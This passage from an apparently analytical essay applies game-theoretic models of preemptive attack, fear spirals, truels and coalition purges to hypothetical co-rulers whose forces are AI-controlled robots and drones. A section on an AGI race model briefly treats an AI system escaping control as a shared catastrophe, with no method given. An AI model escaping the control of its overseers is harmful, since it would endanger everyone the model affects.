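Co-rulers probably belong near the bottom of the table. A surprise attack is likely to kill its victim, and few people would rather be killed than fight, so d probably exceeds almost every possible ruler's cost of attacking.

### What talk can do

A and B may not be able to reassure each other just by saying that they want peace, because every ruler, including a hawk, wants his colleague to hold back and so has a reason to say whatever is most calming. If everyone says the same thing, the words carry no information and the spiral continues as before.

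Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this. All rulers want a passive colleague, but they do not all care equally about knowing what he will do. A hawk will attack whatever his colleague does, so knowing this does not help him. A very peaceable ruler wants above all to avoid a fight. Between them are rulers who would lose fairly little by fighting but still prefer peace. They want to hold back if their colleague is passive and attack if he attacks, so they will accept a greater risk of a fight in exchange for knowing which he will do.

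Suppose each ruler says either "Hawk" or "Dove" before acting, in a case where all of them would strike without these messages (c̄ = 1, μ = 0.05, d = 1.1). The solution to Baliga and Sjöström's equations then divides the rulers as follows.

| Ruler | Cost c | Share | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.268 | 26.8% | "Dove" |
| Fairly tough | 0.268 to 0.383 | 11.5% | "Hawk" |
| Peaceable | Above 0.383 | 61.7% | "Dove" |

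If both say "Hawk", both hold back, because the message shows that neither is an actual hawk. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both strike. If both say "Dove", the peaceable rulers hold back and the very tough ones strike.

No ruler gains by changing his message. A fairly tough ruler with a cost of 0.33 expects a payoff of about −0.29 if he says "Hawk". If he says "Dove" and then behaves like a peaceable ruler, he expects −0.33, because he sometimes trusts a very tough ruler. If he says "Dove" and then always strikes, he expects −0.30. Very tough rulers do best by saying "Dove", since they can then surprise the peaceable ones.

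After two "Dove" messages, each ruler still faces a 30% chance that the other is lying. That risk would make any ruler with a cost below 0.368 strike, but rulers with costs between 0.268 and 0.383 have said "Hawk", so they are not among those who said "Dove". This gap, which Baliga and Sjöström later called a firewall, stops the spiral.

In this example, talk raises the chance of peace from zero to 39%, or to 45% in a second solution of the same equations. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance comes arbitrarily close to certainty if μ is small enough, but here it rises slowly as μ falls. It is 58% with 1% hawks and 82% with one hawk in a thousand. The scheme breaks down once the share of hawks reaches slightly under 10%, because no dividing lines then satisfy the equations. Too many of those who say "Dove" would be lying for any cautious ruler to take the risk.

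The rulers could also ignore each other's messages, and if one did, the other would be right to do the same. Talking does not help if the danger comes from faulty sensors, because they can give false alarms whatever the rulers intend.

Hitler was an insincere dove in Baliga and Sjöström's sense. In a 1935 naval accord, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. British leaders knew they could not easily measure his strength, but they thought trusting him was worth the risk. Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, describes a case closer to that of co-rulers, because the armed leaders met in person. Greek mercenaries and a Persian army were watching each other's movements with growing alarm, and the Greek commander told his Persian counterpart that meeting in person was the best cure for such misunderstandings. Baliga and Sjöström quote the speech but leave out what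 followed. According to Xenophon, the Persian gave a friendly reply, invited the Greek generals to his tent and seized them, and the Persians later beheaded them.

Baliga and Sjöström warned that their result on talk is irrelevant to the outbreak of war if the first-strike advantage is large. In the running example, μ is 4 and d is 10. If no ruler would rather be struck than fight, all costs lie below 10. If those costs are also evenly spread, at least 40% of rulers are hawks. Talk could help co-rulers whose surprise attacks gain little over an open fight, but not rulers who could each destroy the other's forces in one night.

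### A third party who wants a fight

Talk can also do harm. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an extremist who can only make a public statement. Suppose he is A's intelligence chief. He wants A to strike regardless of A's cost of striking, which he knows and B does not. He would also like B to stay passive. A and B know all this about him.

The chief can influence the rulers if each expects the other to react to him, even though it seems that they should ignore him. In the milder case, d = 0.8, 20% of rulers strike and peace has a 64% chance. When the model is solved with these numbers, the chief provokes if A's cost is between 0.38 and 0.65. With a cost in this range, A would have held back if left alone. After the provocation, B strikes unless he is a dove, which gives an 80% chance that he strikes, and A strikes because he expects this.

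The chief says nothing if A's cost is below 0.38, since A will strike anyway and a provocation would only alert B. He also says nothing if it is above 0.65, because A would hold back even if provoked. B can therefore infer from his silence that A is not one of the rulers who could have been provoked. Dangerous rulers make up a larger share of those who remain, so B's chance of striking rises from 20% to 44%. Across all cases, the chance of peace falls to 20%. Every kind of A and B is worse off, including a hawkish A who shares the chief's taste for fighting.

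A ruler cannot safely ignore the chief unless the other ruler does too, because the other will react. If both could agree to ignore him, the damage would disappear, but Baliga and Sjöström doubt that the agreement would hold, since the rulers may not trust each other to keep it. They also suggest that a ruler who does not answer a provocation may look weak. One of their examples is the attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's military intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

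Followers can also push a ruler towards war if they would remove him for seeming soft. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model they built with David Lucca, in which leaders need different amounts of support at home. The most aggressive leader is one who loses power only if he holds back while the other side attacks. A dictator who needs no support is less aggressive, and he reacts less strongly to a growing threat than a fully democratic leader does. If AI-controlled force frees a co-ruler from a faction that would punish weakness, it removes one reason to strike, but it also removes the officers who might have refused to carry out the attack.

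### When fear restrains instead

All of this holds only if d is greater than μ. If μ is greater, a ruler gains more by striking a passive colleague than he saves by striking one who is about to attack, so expecting an attack makes him less willing to strike, as in the game of Chicken. The provocateur then has no influence, but a pacifist in A's camp can persuade A to back down, which makes B more aggressive.

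Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derived the payoffs from a dispute over territory to find out when conflicts have one form or the other. Each side holds part of the territory and can send its army to occupy more. If only one side advances, the other concedes in equilibrium, because the first takes only as much as the other will give up without a fight. War breaks out only if both advance. Fear then leads to aggression only if war does little harm and moving first is a large advantage; otherwise the game is Chicken.

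Suppose each side holds half the territory and values a share at its square root, so the whole is worth 1 and half is worth 0.71. If war costs each side more than 0.21, the game is Chicken no matter how large the advantage of moving first. If war costs 0.1, fear makes a side more aggressive only when moving first raises an even chance of winning to at least 79%. These results depend on the square root, which makes a side care more about keeping what it has than about taking more. If rulers would instead gamble everything on total control, the game would always be Chicken.

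This result would be good news for co-rulers if they could always concede, but a ruler whose colleague's drones are already firing at him has nothing left to concede. A footnote in the same paper acknowledges that surprise attacks that automatically bring war could reverse the result. Baliga and Sjöström work out this case in their 2024 survey, showing that when any attack means war and there is any advantage to striking first, a ruler is more inclined to strike the more he expects to be struck, however terrible the war would be.

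In the survey's model, suppose A has half of something worth 1 and would have an even chance of winning it all in an open fight. Striking first raises his chance to 80%, being struck first lowers it to 20%, and his private cost of striking is 0.05. If war costs him 0.5, he does better to strike when he thinks the other ruler is more than 50% likely to attack. If war costs him 2, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A more destructive war therefore makes him more willing to wait, but he will still strike if he is sure enough that the other ruler will attack.

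The cost of war also determines whether there are any hawks to start the spiral. If war costs 0.2, a lone attacker with no private cost can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 he has in peace. If war costs 0.5, he can expect only 0.3, so no ruler wants to strike a peaceful colleague. Both rulers would still strike if each were convinced that the other would, but there are no hawks to start that reasoning.

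Co-rulers could face either kind of conflict. If B's police robots take over a district that A has always run, A can give up the district and live, so fear may keep both of them cautious. If the robots attack A himself, he has no such choice. But the robots may look the same to A in both cases when they set out.

### Rulers who have known each other for years

The spiral needs real uncertainty. In the worst case above, everyone struck because there were rulers at every level of cost, so each round frightened a few more into striking. If 5% of rulers are still hawks and d is still 1.1, but every other ruler has a cost above 0.5, the hawks can frighten only rulers with a cost below 0.1025 into striking. No other ruler has a cost that low, so the remaining 95% can hold back. Baliga and Sjöström note that an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd has no spiral for this reason, since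 it includes only greedy states and states that want security. Mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, but nothing would force the rulers into it.

Years of working together might produce such a gap. A may be unable to rule out that B is a secret tyrant, but he may be sure that B is either a tyrant or a man who hates bloodshed, with nothing in between. It would even be enough for one of the two rulers to be well understood. If everyone knows that B's cost is above 0.1025, there is an equilibrium in which B holds back, and A does too unless he is a hawk. The knowledge has to be shared, so it does not help if A has privately concluded that B is harmless but B does not know that A thinks so.

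Baliga and Sjöström also assume that one player's cost of attacking reveals nothing about the other's, because reluctance to attack depends on a leader's own psychology, morals and politics. But co-rulers live in the same capital, draw on the same treasury and may buy weapons from the same makers, so their costs probably rise and fall together. A ruler who notices that his own cost has fallen will suspect that his colleague's has too. This link between their costs is no reason for optimism, because, according to Baliga and Sjöström, other theorists have shown that closely related costs can lead to a single outcome just as great uncertainty can.

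The game is also played only once. The 2019 paper extends the territorial quarrel to two periods. In its example, each side would advance with a probability of 20% if the game ended after one period. With two periods, neither advances in the first, because a side that loses ground becomes more aggressive later. In the second and last period, each again advances with a probability of 20%. This kind of caution could protect rulers' ministries, since a ruler who takes one from a colleague has to live with his resentment. It does not protect the colleague's life, because he cannot try to recover what he lost if he is dead.

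A's knowledge of B can also go out of date. A got to know B when B could attack only by persuading officers to join him, which was difficult. If B no longer needs officers, attacking has become easier for him by an amount that A has never observed. The African rulers in Roessler's study purged allies with whom they had come to power, so knowing these allies for some time had not kept the rulers from fearing them.

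## How lasting joint rule and small doubts change the calculation

So far A and B have chosen only once, but co-rulers face the same choice every night. A ruler who strikes tonight gives up the prospect of many more peaceful nights. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) modelled this trade-off in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. They had neighbouring armed groups in mind, but thought the same intuitions applied to countries and even to individuals.

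### Peace as a stream of payoffs

In each period both players choose at the same moment whether to attack. If neither does, each receives π (pi) and the game moves on to the next period. Once either attacks, the game ends and each player receives F, W or S, which sum up the war and everything after it. A payoff one period away counts only δ (delta) times as much as the same payoff now, with δ below 1. Permanent peace is therefore worth

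π + δπ + δ²π + … = π ÷ (1 − δ).

If π is 1 and δ is 0.9, this comes to 10, the value of V in the running example. δ may be below 1 because the rulers are impatient. A 10% chance each period that joint rule ends for some outside reason and leaves them with nothing has the same effect.

If both players know all of this, and know that the other knows it, peace can last as long as neither gains by attacking a rival who would always have held back:

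F ≤ π ÷ (1 − δ).

W and S do not affect the calculation, because two players who are certain of each other's restraint never have to consider being surprised. With F at 8, A and B can keep ruling together indefinitely, and could even if a period of peace were worth only 0.8.

A period of peace is worth 1 to A and an attack is worth 8, so only the value of later periods holds him back. Suppose the constitution dissolves the joint government on a fixed day and nothing the rulers value comes afterwards. In the last period, both attack. In the period before, restraint is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to a ruler who expects a fight in the last period. This is less than 8, so both attack then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so joint rule collapses in the first one. An open-ended arrangement avoids this problem.

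As in the game played once, mutual attack remains an equilibrium too.

### Why tiny doubts matter

Chassang and Padró i Miquel then let the value of peace vary from period to period and gave each player his own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. They proved that, however small the errors become, peace between two equally placed players can last only if

F − π ÷ (1 − δ) + W − S < 0.

The first two terms are the predatory motive and the last two are the preemptive motive. For A and B, the sum is 8 − 10 + 4 − 0 = 2, so peace fails even though both are practically certain that peace is worth 10 to each of them.

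Suppose each ruler estimates the value of continued peace with an error of at most 0.1 either way, with all errors in that range equally likely. Before making their estimates, the rulers thought all values about equally likely. A ruler strikes if their estimate is below 8, because an attack then seems better than peace.

Now suppose A's estimate is 8.1. He prefers peace, but there is a one in eight chance that B's estimate is below 8 and that B will strike. A's break-even probability is only 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 4), or about 2.4%, so he strikes too. B can work this out, so he must expect an attack from any A with an estimate up to 8.1. If B's own estimate is 8.2, that is enough to make him strike. The estimate below which a ruler strikes keeps rising in this way.

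Each step is smaller than the one before, since a ruler who values peace more will accept more danger for its sake. The line stops where a ruler whose estimate falls exactly on it is willing to hold back. He thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below his own, so his break-even probability must be one half, which happens at F + W − S = 12. The line passes 10, the true value, after about thirty steps. If the errors were ten times smaller, this would take about ten times as many steps, but the line would still stop at 12.

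Neither ruler ever believes that peace is worth less than 8. If A's estimate is 10, he knows that B's is at least 9.8. But he also knows that if B's estimate is 9.8, B cannot rule out that A's is 9.6. Each further link of "he thinks that I think" lowers the possible estimate by another 0.2, and after ten links the rulers can no longer exclude an estimate of 8. The small errors supply the rule that Schelling lacked when he gave up adding a series of this kind.

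An earlier paper, *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson 1993), proved the general result that in games with two players and two choices, both players must choose the risk-dominant action as errors of this sort shrink toward zero. The comparison of F + W with V + S served above as a rule of thumb for an ignorant player, but here it determines what two extremely well-informed players do.

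Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that a frightened ruler doesn't have to reason through thirty steps, because he reaches the same choice by treating the other player as equally likely to take either action. They offer this as a shortcut for economists who want to find the outcome, and admit that it does not fully describe how the players themselves reason.

A more serious limitation, which Yildiz shows in *Global Games*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is that the result depends on the players' private estimates being much more precise than the expectations they share beforehand. If the shared expectations are precise enough in comparison, they can tip the outcome either way, and a high shared estimate of the value of cooperation favours cooperation. Co-rulers who meet together and read the same reports share many expectations, so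 the formula may be too pessimistic about them. It may fit them better as each comes to rely on a separate AI system for private briefings.

The formula is too hopeful in another respect, because meeting it does not guarantee peace. Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, found that when either side can end a lasting relationship, private doubts narrow the range of possible outcomes but still leave more than one. In the model of conflict, mutual attack always remains possible, however much the rulers value peace.

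### Making a surprise less terrible

Suppose S rises from 0 to 3 for both rulers. The sum becomes 8 − 10 + 4 − 3 = −1, and peace can last again. The value of peace and the reward for a successful attack are unchanged, but each ruler would lose less if he waited and was attacked, and knows that this is also true of the other. Any S above 2 would be enough. S might be that high for a ruler who could count on escaping abroad with his family, or if part of his force would survive an attack.

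When the rulers' payoffs differ, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition is that peace can last if the product of the two rulers' V − F exceeds the product of their W − S. This is the same as requiring their break-even probabilities to add up to more than 1. The total is ⅔ in the running example and 1⅓ if S is 3 for both rulers. If only A's S rises to 3, the total is exactly 1, and a little more protection for A would secure peace. B is as exposed as before, but A has less reason to fear him, so he has less reason to fear A.

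### Why moderate weapons can be worse than terrible ones

If payoffs are common knowledge, adding weapons on both sides always helps peace, because war does more damage, which lowers F, and only F matters. With small doubts about payoffs, peace has to be worth more than F + W − S, and weapons can raise this sum if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt anyone else. Chassang and Padró i Miquel wanted to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the Cold War rivals from fighting directly, while semi-automatic rifles seem to fuel civil wars in Africa.

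In their benchmark model, the sides fight over a prize, and each side's expected share of it equals its share of the weapons in action. Each side suffers damage that depends on the force that hits it. Surprise increases the attacker's effective force and reduces the victim's. Suppose the prize is worth 8, and surprise doubles the attacker's force and halves the victim's. A force of 10 units or more does damage worth 6, and a smaller one does none.

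| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | F + W − S | Can a peace worth 10 survive small doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 6 | 6.4 | 4 | −4.4 | 14.8 | No |
| 30 | 0.4 | −2 | −4.4 | 2.8 | Yes |

With 6 weapons a side, only a surprise attack is strong enough to do the damage, so all of that damage falls on S, and waiting becomes much more dangerous. With 30, even the halved force of a surprised victim can do the same damage to the attacker, so striking first no longer protects anyone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel proved that peace has its best chance when stocks are very large, provided that who struck first then matters as little as possible. Co-rulers reach the last row only if a ruler's forces can still do great harm after a successful surprise attack on him. If killing B also stops B's robots, buying more robots leaves A and B in the middle row.

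A might buy protection instead, such as a bunker or a system that shoots down drones. In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008), the same economists found that this can backfire. A shield softens a surprise attack on A, but it also softens B's retaliation if A was the attacker, so A's F rises together with his S. It helps on the night of the surprise and in every later period of the war, and only the first of these benefits makes A less anxious to strike preemptively. By their formula, with the payoffs of the running example and δ at 0.9, a shield worth 0.1 to A in an ordinary period of fighting has to be worth more than 0.92 on the first night, or peace becomes harder to keep. (I assume here that the shield also takes 0.1 from B's gain if B attacks by surprise.)

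An ally who helps A only against an unprovoked attack does not have this drawback. His help raises A's S and lowers B's F, but does not protect A if he attacks first. If it improves A's position by 0.25 in each period after a surprise attack and worsens B's by as much, peace between A and B survives small doubts, even though B has no ally. The ally must be able to tell who struck first, since otherwise his help has the same effect as another shield.

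### Unequal rulers

Inequality endangers peace under shared knowledge, because the stronger side's F rises, but it may help when there are small doubts. In the same benchmark, with a prize of 9.5, no damage, and peace worth 10 to each ruler, two equally armed rulers have break-even probabilities of about 46% each. These add up to less than 100%, so peace fails.

If A instead has nine times as many weapons as B, he is more tempted to strike first, and his break-even probability falls to 28%. B's rises to 91%, because he would probably lose whether he struck first or not. The two now add up to more than 100%, so peace can last. A knows that B has almost nothing to gain from a surprise attack, so A has little reason to strike first to prevent one.

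Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that outsiders who try to equalise the strength of rival groups may do harm. They did not recommend a monopoly of force, because the weaker side must still be able to make conquest unattractive. In the example, conquest is unattractive only because I set the prize below the value of peace. If A thought ruling alone was worth 12, he would attack B unless B could do him enough damage. The calculation also assumes that A and B continue to benefit equally from peace, but a ruler with nine times the force may well demand more than half of the budget. The model leaves out such bargaining.

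### Outsiders who stop the war

An outside power might promise to end any war between the rulers and impose a settlement. The running example can show the effect if its payoffs are spread over time. A surprise attacker gets 2.6 in the first period of war and 0.6 in each later one, two rulers who attack together each get 0.4 in every period, and the victim of a surprise attack gets nothing. With δ at 0.9, the discounted totals are 8, 4 and 0. Suppose the settlement is worth 0.7 a period to each ruler. The table gives the minimum that peace must be worth per period for it to last.

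| Outsiders intervene | With shared knowledge | With small doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| After five periods | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| After three periods | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| After one period | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| At once | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A period of joint rule is worth 1. With shared knowledge, a delayed rescue only makes peace harder to keep, because it shortens the war that would have punished the attacker. With small doubts, it also makes waiting less frightening, because it shortens the victim's suffering. Here the second effect is stronger, and a promise to intervene within three periods is enough to keep the peace. This result depends on the victim's disadvantage lasting. If he could recover and hit back effectively, a late intervention would mostly rescue the attacker, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that staying out would be better.

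For co-rulers, the outsider would have to be a foreign state or another ruler. It would have to intervene before the attack succeeded, because a later settlement would not help a ruler who had already been killed.

### When waiting itself is dangerous

In the model so far, the players face the same choice in every period. In a preemption game, they choose when to move, and each would like to wait but fears moving second. Suppose A and B both know that an attack by either of them has a 10% chance of success in month one, 20% in month two, and so on, until success is certain in month ten. Joint rule therefore cannot last. Sole rule is worth 10 and defeat 0.

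A would like to wait until month ten. But if B strikes in month nine, A can expect only 1, so A would rather strike in month eight and expect 8. B sees this and prefers month seven. This reasoning stops at month five, when striking and being struck are both worth 5. So the attack comes when it has an even chance of failing, although both men wanted more time to prepare.

Economists developed such games to study firms racing to adopt a technology or win a patent. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) applied them to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do all human cognitive work at superhuman speed. His players are two sovereign competitors, not co-rulers, and each decides whether to deploy such a system before the other.

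Let G be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the loss to each player if the system escapes control, and q the probability that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect

q × G − (1 − q) × D − I,

and the follower can expect

−(1 − q) × D.

The disaster strikes both players, so D cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize G exceeds I ÷ q. With I = 10, q = 0.5 and D = 100, a player prefers to lead if the prize exceeds 20, but expects a profit from deploying only if it exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". At a prize of 60, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50, so each player rushes to lead, accepting an expected loss to avoid a larger one. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 220 and the lower one stays at 20.

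Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack survives by waiting, because its rival dares not strike. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −50, D no longer cancels, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, Tan assumes that the loser cannot retaliate because the winner would dominate it in every field. He takes this assumption from earlier writing about superintelligence and does not derive it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states could deter each other before anyone wins, by threatening to sabotage or even bomb a rival's AI projects, and that each would slow down if all of them could do this and knew it. It concedes that a missile strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear escalation.

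I think the cancellation depends even more on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither player moves, much as the British railway memorandum left out V. In his example, both players get 0 in that case. If a tie gives each an even chance of being the leader, then V = 0, F = −30, W = −40 and S = −50. This is a stag hunt in which deploying is better only if the rival is more than 75% likely to deploy. Doubling D raises that threshold to 89%, so a worse disaster does favour restraint when the rival might hold back. A 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that cooperation can be stable if the risk is large enough. Tan replies that the report describes the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration is the default.

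Two of Tan's extensions also seem to apply to co-rulers. A player who thinks his own system is safer than his rival's has an additional reason to go first, which gets stronger as D grows. Similarly, a ruler who is convinced that his colleague's robots will one day go out of control might think he has a duty to disarm him. Tan also expects monitoring to calm the players while both are far from the finish and to alarm them near the end, when the one who is behind can see that he is about to lose.

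Shared damage matters more to co-rulers than to Tan's players because co-rulers already have a peace worth keeping. Suppose any war between A and B would wreck the capital and reduce each ruler's payoff by 5, whoever started it. F falls to 3, W to −1 and S to −5. W − S is still 4, but V − F grows from 2 to 7. The break-even probability rises from one third to 64%, so the peace can now hold despite the small doubts that broke it before.

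## What changes with three or more rulers

So far ruler A has had only B to fear. With C back and two more co-rulers, D and E, A has four rivals. His payoffs are still 10, 8, 4 and 0, and he still does better to strike once the chance of an attack on him passes one third. If B were his only rival, he would have to think B more than one third likely to attack. With four rivals, he does better to strike first even if he thinks each is only 10% likely to strike tonight. The chance that all four hold back is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one strikes.

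If A has n rivals and gives each of them the same probability q of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The suspicion of each rival at which this reaches one third falls quickly as the group grows.

| Number of rivals | Suspicion of each that makes striking pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 9 | 4% |

### When suspicions add up and when they do not

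The 34% figure assumes that the four rivals decide independently. If they would all strike on the same nights, because of a pact or a false rumour that reached them all, the chance of an attack is only 10%, though S may be lower because A would face four attackers at once. If only one of them could be plotting at any time, the four chances add up to 40%.

A also assumes that whoever strikes will strike him. If each striker instead picks one of his four colleagues at random, each rival is only 2.5% likely to attack A, and A's total risk of being attacked is less than 10%. That risk would not reach one third until A thought each colleague was 38% likely to strike. These figures understate the danger if the winner of a fight between B and C would turn on A next.

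The payoffs may also change. To get F, A now has to disarm four people in one night. If the difficulty lowers F from 8 to 6, his break-even probability rises to one half, and he can put each rival's chance of attacking as high as 16% before he does better by striking. If he can reach only B, his strike leaves C, D and E untouched. There was already a 27% chance that at least one of them would attack him, and now they have seen him attack B. But each of five rulers probably has a smaller share of power than each of two, which lowers V. If V falls to 9 and the other payoffs keep their original values, A will strike if he thinks each rival has more than a 5.4% chance of attacking.

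More rulers also make the fear spiral worse. In the milder of the earlier examples from Baliga and Sjöström's two-player model, 5% of rulers were hawks and 20% ended up striking. The model can be extended to three rulers by assuming that their costs of striking are independent, that one strike hits both rivals, and that being attacked by two rivals is no worse than being attacked by one. Each ruler then faces a 9.75% chance that at least one rival is a hawk. The share who strike therefore rises from 5% to 12%, then to 22% and 35%, and stops only at 75%. The chance of peace falls from 64% with two rulers to about 1.5% with three.

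### Fear of the survivors

A third ruler can also make A hesitate, because a fight uses up weapons and attention, and anyone who survives it may take advantage. Suppose that one time in four when A strikes, a surviving colleague finishes him off, leaving him with 0. F then falls from 8 to 6 and W from 4 to 3, and A's break-even probability rises from one third to 57%. If this happens half the time, the break-even probability is 75%.

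The third ruler, who might punish an attacker, might also attack first. With two rivals and a break-even probability of 57%, A can believe each is up to 35% likely to attack before striking first becomes his better choice. That is slightly more than he could tolerate from B alone if there were no C. In this example, a one-in-four chance of punishment by a survivor offsets the danger that the third ruler adds.

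Game theorists study this kind of exposure in the truel, a duel among three people. If all three are perfect shots and there is no last round, anyone who kills an opponent gives the surviving opponent the next shot. *Quantum two and three person duels* notes that the reluctance to fire is clearest with three perfect shots. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025), a study of struggles inside juntas, likewise notes that triumvirates are fairly stable in truel models if everyone shoots well enough.

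Restraint fails if everyone knows when the shooting must stop, just as it failed when joint rule had a fixed end date. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, studied three perfect shots who play a fixed number of rounds. Each player wants above all to survive, and then wants as few of the others as possible to survive. In every version, at least one player shoots. In a single round where all three fire at once, one equilibrium has the first shooting the second, the second shooting the third and the third shooting the first. All of them die, and none could have saved himself by holding his fire. Restraint by all three can be a rational choice in the simultaneous games, but only under an agreement that someone can enforce.

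The players in these models have a predatory motive, because each would rather be alone than coexist with two rivals. Co-rulers who prefer V to F have no such motive. For them, as in the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for everyone to hold back, even in a single round, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to attack.

### Who becomes the first target

The players in a truel usually differ in skill. Suppose A hits his target 80% of the time, B 60% and C 40%. Before each shot, one survivor is chosen at random to fire, and the game goes on until only one is left. A should aim at B, because he would rather face C in the final duel. B and C should both aim at A for the same reason.

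A scores the first hit four times in nine, because his accuracy is 0.8 out of a combined 1.8. B is then out, and A beats C two times in three. The other five times in nine, B or C scores the first hit and A is out. B then beats C 60% of the time. A therefore wins 30% of all truels, B 33% and C 37%. In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Ferguson credits this result to the economist Martin Shubik, who proposed the game in 1954.

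Amengual and Toral show in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* how three duellists, A, B and C, choose their targets when their accuracies are 100%, 80% and 50% respectively. If A and B both aim at C, and C aims at B, A wins 58% of the time and C only 7%. C does slightly better by aiming at A instead. Once C switches, B also gains by aiming at A, and then A gains by aiming at B. After that, nobody can improve his chances by changing target, and A, the strongest player, has the lowest chance of surviving, 29%.

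The paradox can also arise without turns. In *The simultaneous truel*, Kilgour (1971) let all three players fire at once and found that in many cases the poorest marksman has the best chance. If the players fire in a fixed order, the weakest does better to miss on purpose until one of the others is eliminated, because he then gets the first shot at the survivor. According to Ferguson, this gives him a 48% chance of winning when the players' accuracies are 80%, 60% and 40%.

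The first target can still have the best chance of winning. If A never misses, B hits 60% of the time and C hits 30%, A wins 40% of the time, more often than either opponent. The strongest player does worst when the others are only a little weaker and when there are many of them. Amengual and Toral simulated games with four players of random skill and found that the best shots tended to be eliminated first. The most successful players had an accuracy of about 45%.

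Ferguson also let the players choose their weapons. The first to choose does best with a weapon that is 50% accurate, even though he could have one that is 100% accurate. The second then takes 100%, and the third takes slightly less than 50%. The third has the best chance of winning, 5 in 12, compared with 1 in 3 for the second. This suggests that a co-ruler who builds up his drone force to protect himself from B may make himself the obvious target for C and D.

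The standard truel, a three-person duel, allows only one survivor and forbids pacts, but co-rulers can stop after one killing, and two or three of them can plan it together.

### Coalitions that can survive their own success

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*) models purges within a ruling group. Each member has a known amount of power, and any coalition with more power than the rest of the group can remove the rest with certainty. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so everyone who stays gains from a purge. But nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on his partners afterwards, and everyone anticipates this.

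A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to remove the others and self-enforcing itself. Because the definition refers to itself, one applies it to the smallest groups first. One ruler alone is self-enforcing. Two are not, unless they are exactly equal, since the stronger removes the weaker. Three can be, if none is stronger than the other two together.

Suppose rulers A, B and C have 4, 3 and 2 units of force. B and C could remove A together, and both would gain for a while, but C refuses because B would then be the stronger of the two. B refuses to join A against C because B would then be alone with A, who is stronger. C refuses to join A against B for the same reason. The three remain at peace because none of them trusts a partner. If C dies, even of natural causes, nothing protects B from A.

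The pattern continues in larger groups whose members are almost equally strong. A group of four or five cannot last, because any three members hold a majority and can remove the rest, leaving a stable group of three. The five co-rulers at the start of this section would therefore soon be reduced to three. In a group of six, the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power, so they can remove the other three. A group of seven can last, because removing anyone takes at least four members, and the remaining group of four, five or six would be unstable. The next stable size is fifteen.

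These sizes depend on small differences in strength. If all members were exactly equal, a group of two could last, because neither member would have more than half the strength, but a group of three could not. The stable sizes would then be one, two, four and eight. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin set exact ties aside as special cases, which is reasonable for armies because no one can make them exactly equal.

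When strengths differ widely, who is safe depends on the exact numbers. Suppose four rulers have 10, 5, 4 and 3 units of strength. The three weaker ones have 12 between them, and none of them is stronger than the other two combined, so they remove the strongest. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the most powerful individuals can be left out of the ruling coalition. Polborn and Polborn give an example in which the strongest man is safe, with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker men again have a narrow majority, 21 against 20, but after a victory the man with 11 would be stronger than the other two combined, so they will not join him. If the man with 3 died, the man with 20 would be stronger than the remaining two combined and could remove them, so the men with 11 and 7 need the weakest man as much as he needs them.

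In 2009 Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin returned to this type of model to ask whether juntas lead to personal rule. In the model, a junta becomes a dictatorship if one member has more than half of the force, or if an accident gives him more than half. A series of purges does not produce a dictatorship because, as Polborn and Polborn explain, members who foresaw their own removal in the second purge would not help with the first. Any change therefore happens in one step.

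### When the stronger side can lose

Real purges can fail. Polborn and Polborn keep the three rulers and the lack of promises, but make the result of each fight a matter of luck. An attacking side with total power a beats a defending side with total power d with probability

aᵅ ÷ (aᵅ + dᵅ).

The exponent α (alpha) measures how reliably greater force wins. A side with twice its enemy's force wins 80% of the time if α is 2 and 97% if α is 5. If α is very large, the result is almost the same as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

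Two rulers cannot stay at peace in this model unless α is exactly 1. If they have 60% and 40% of the power and α is 2, the stronger wins a fight 69% of the time, more than his 60% share in peace. If α is below 1, the weaker gains by attacking. This agrees with Brams and Kilgour's result for two partners, which also assumes that fights destroy nothing.

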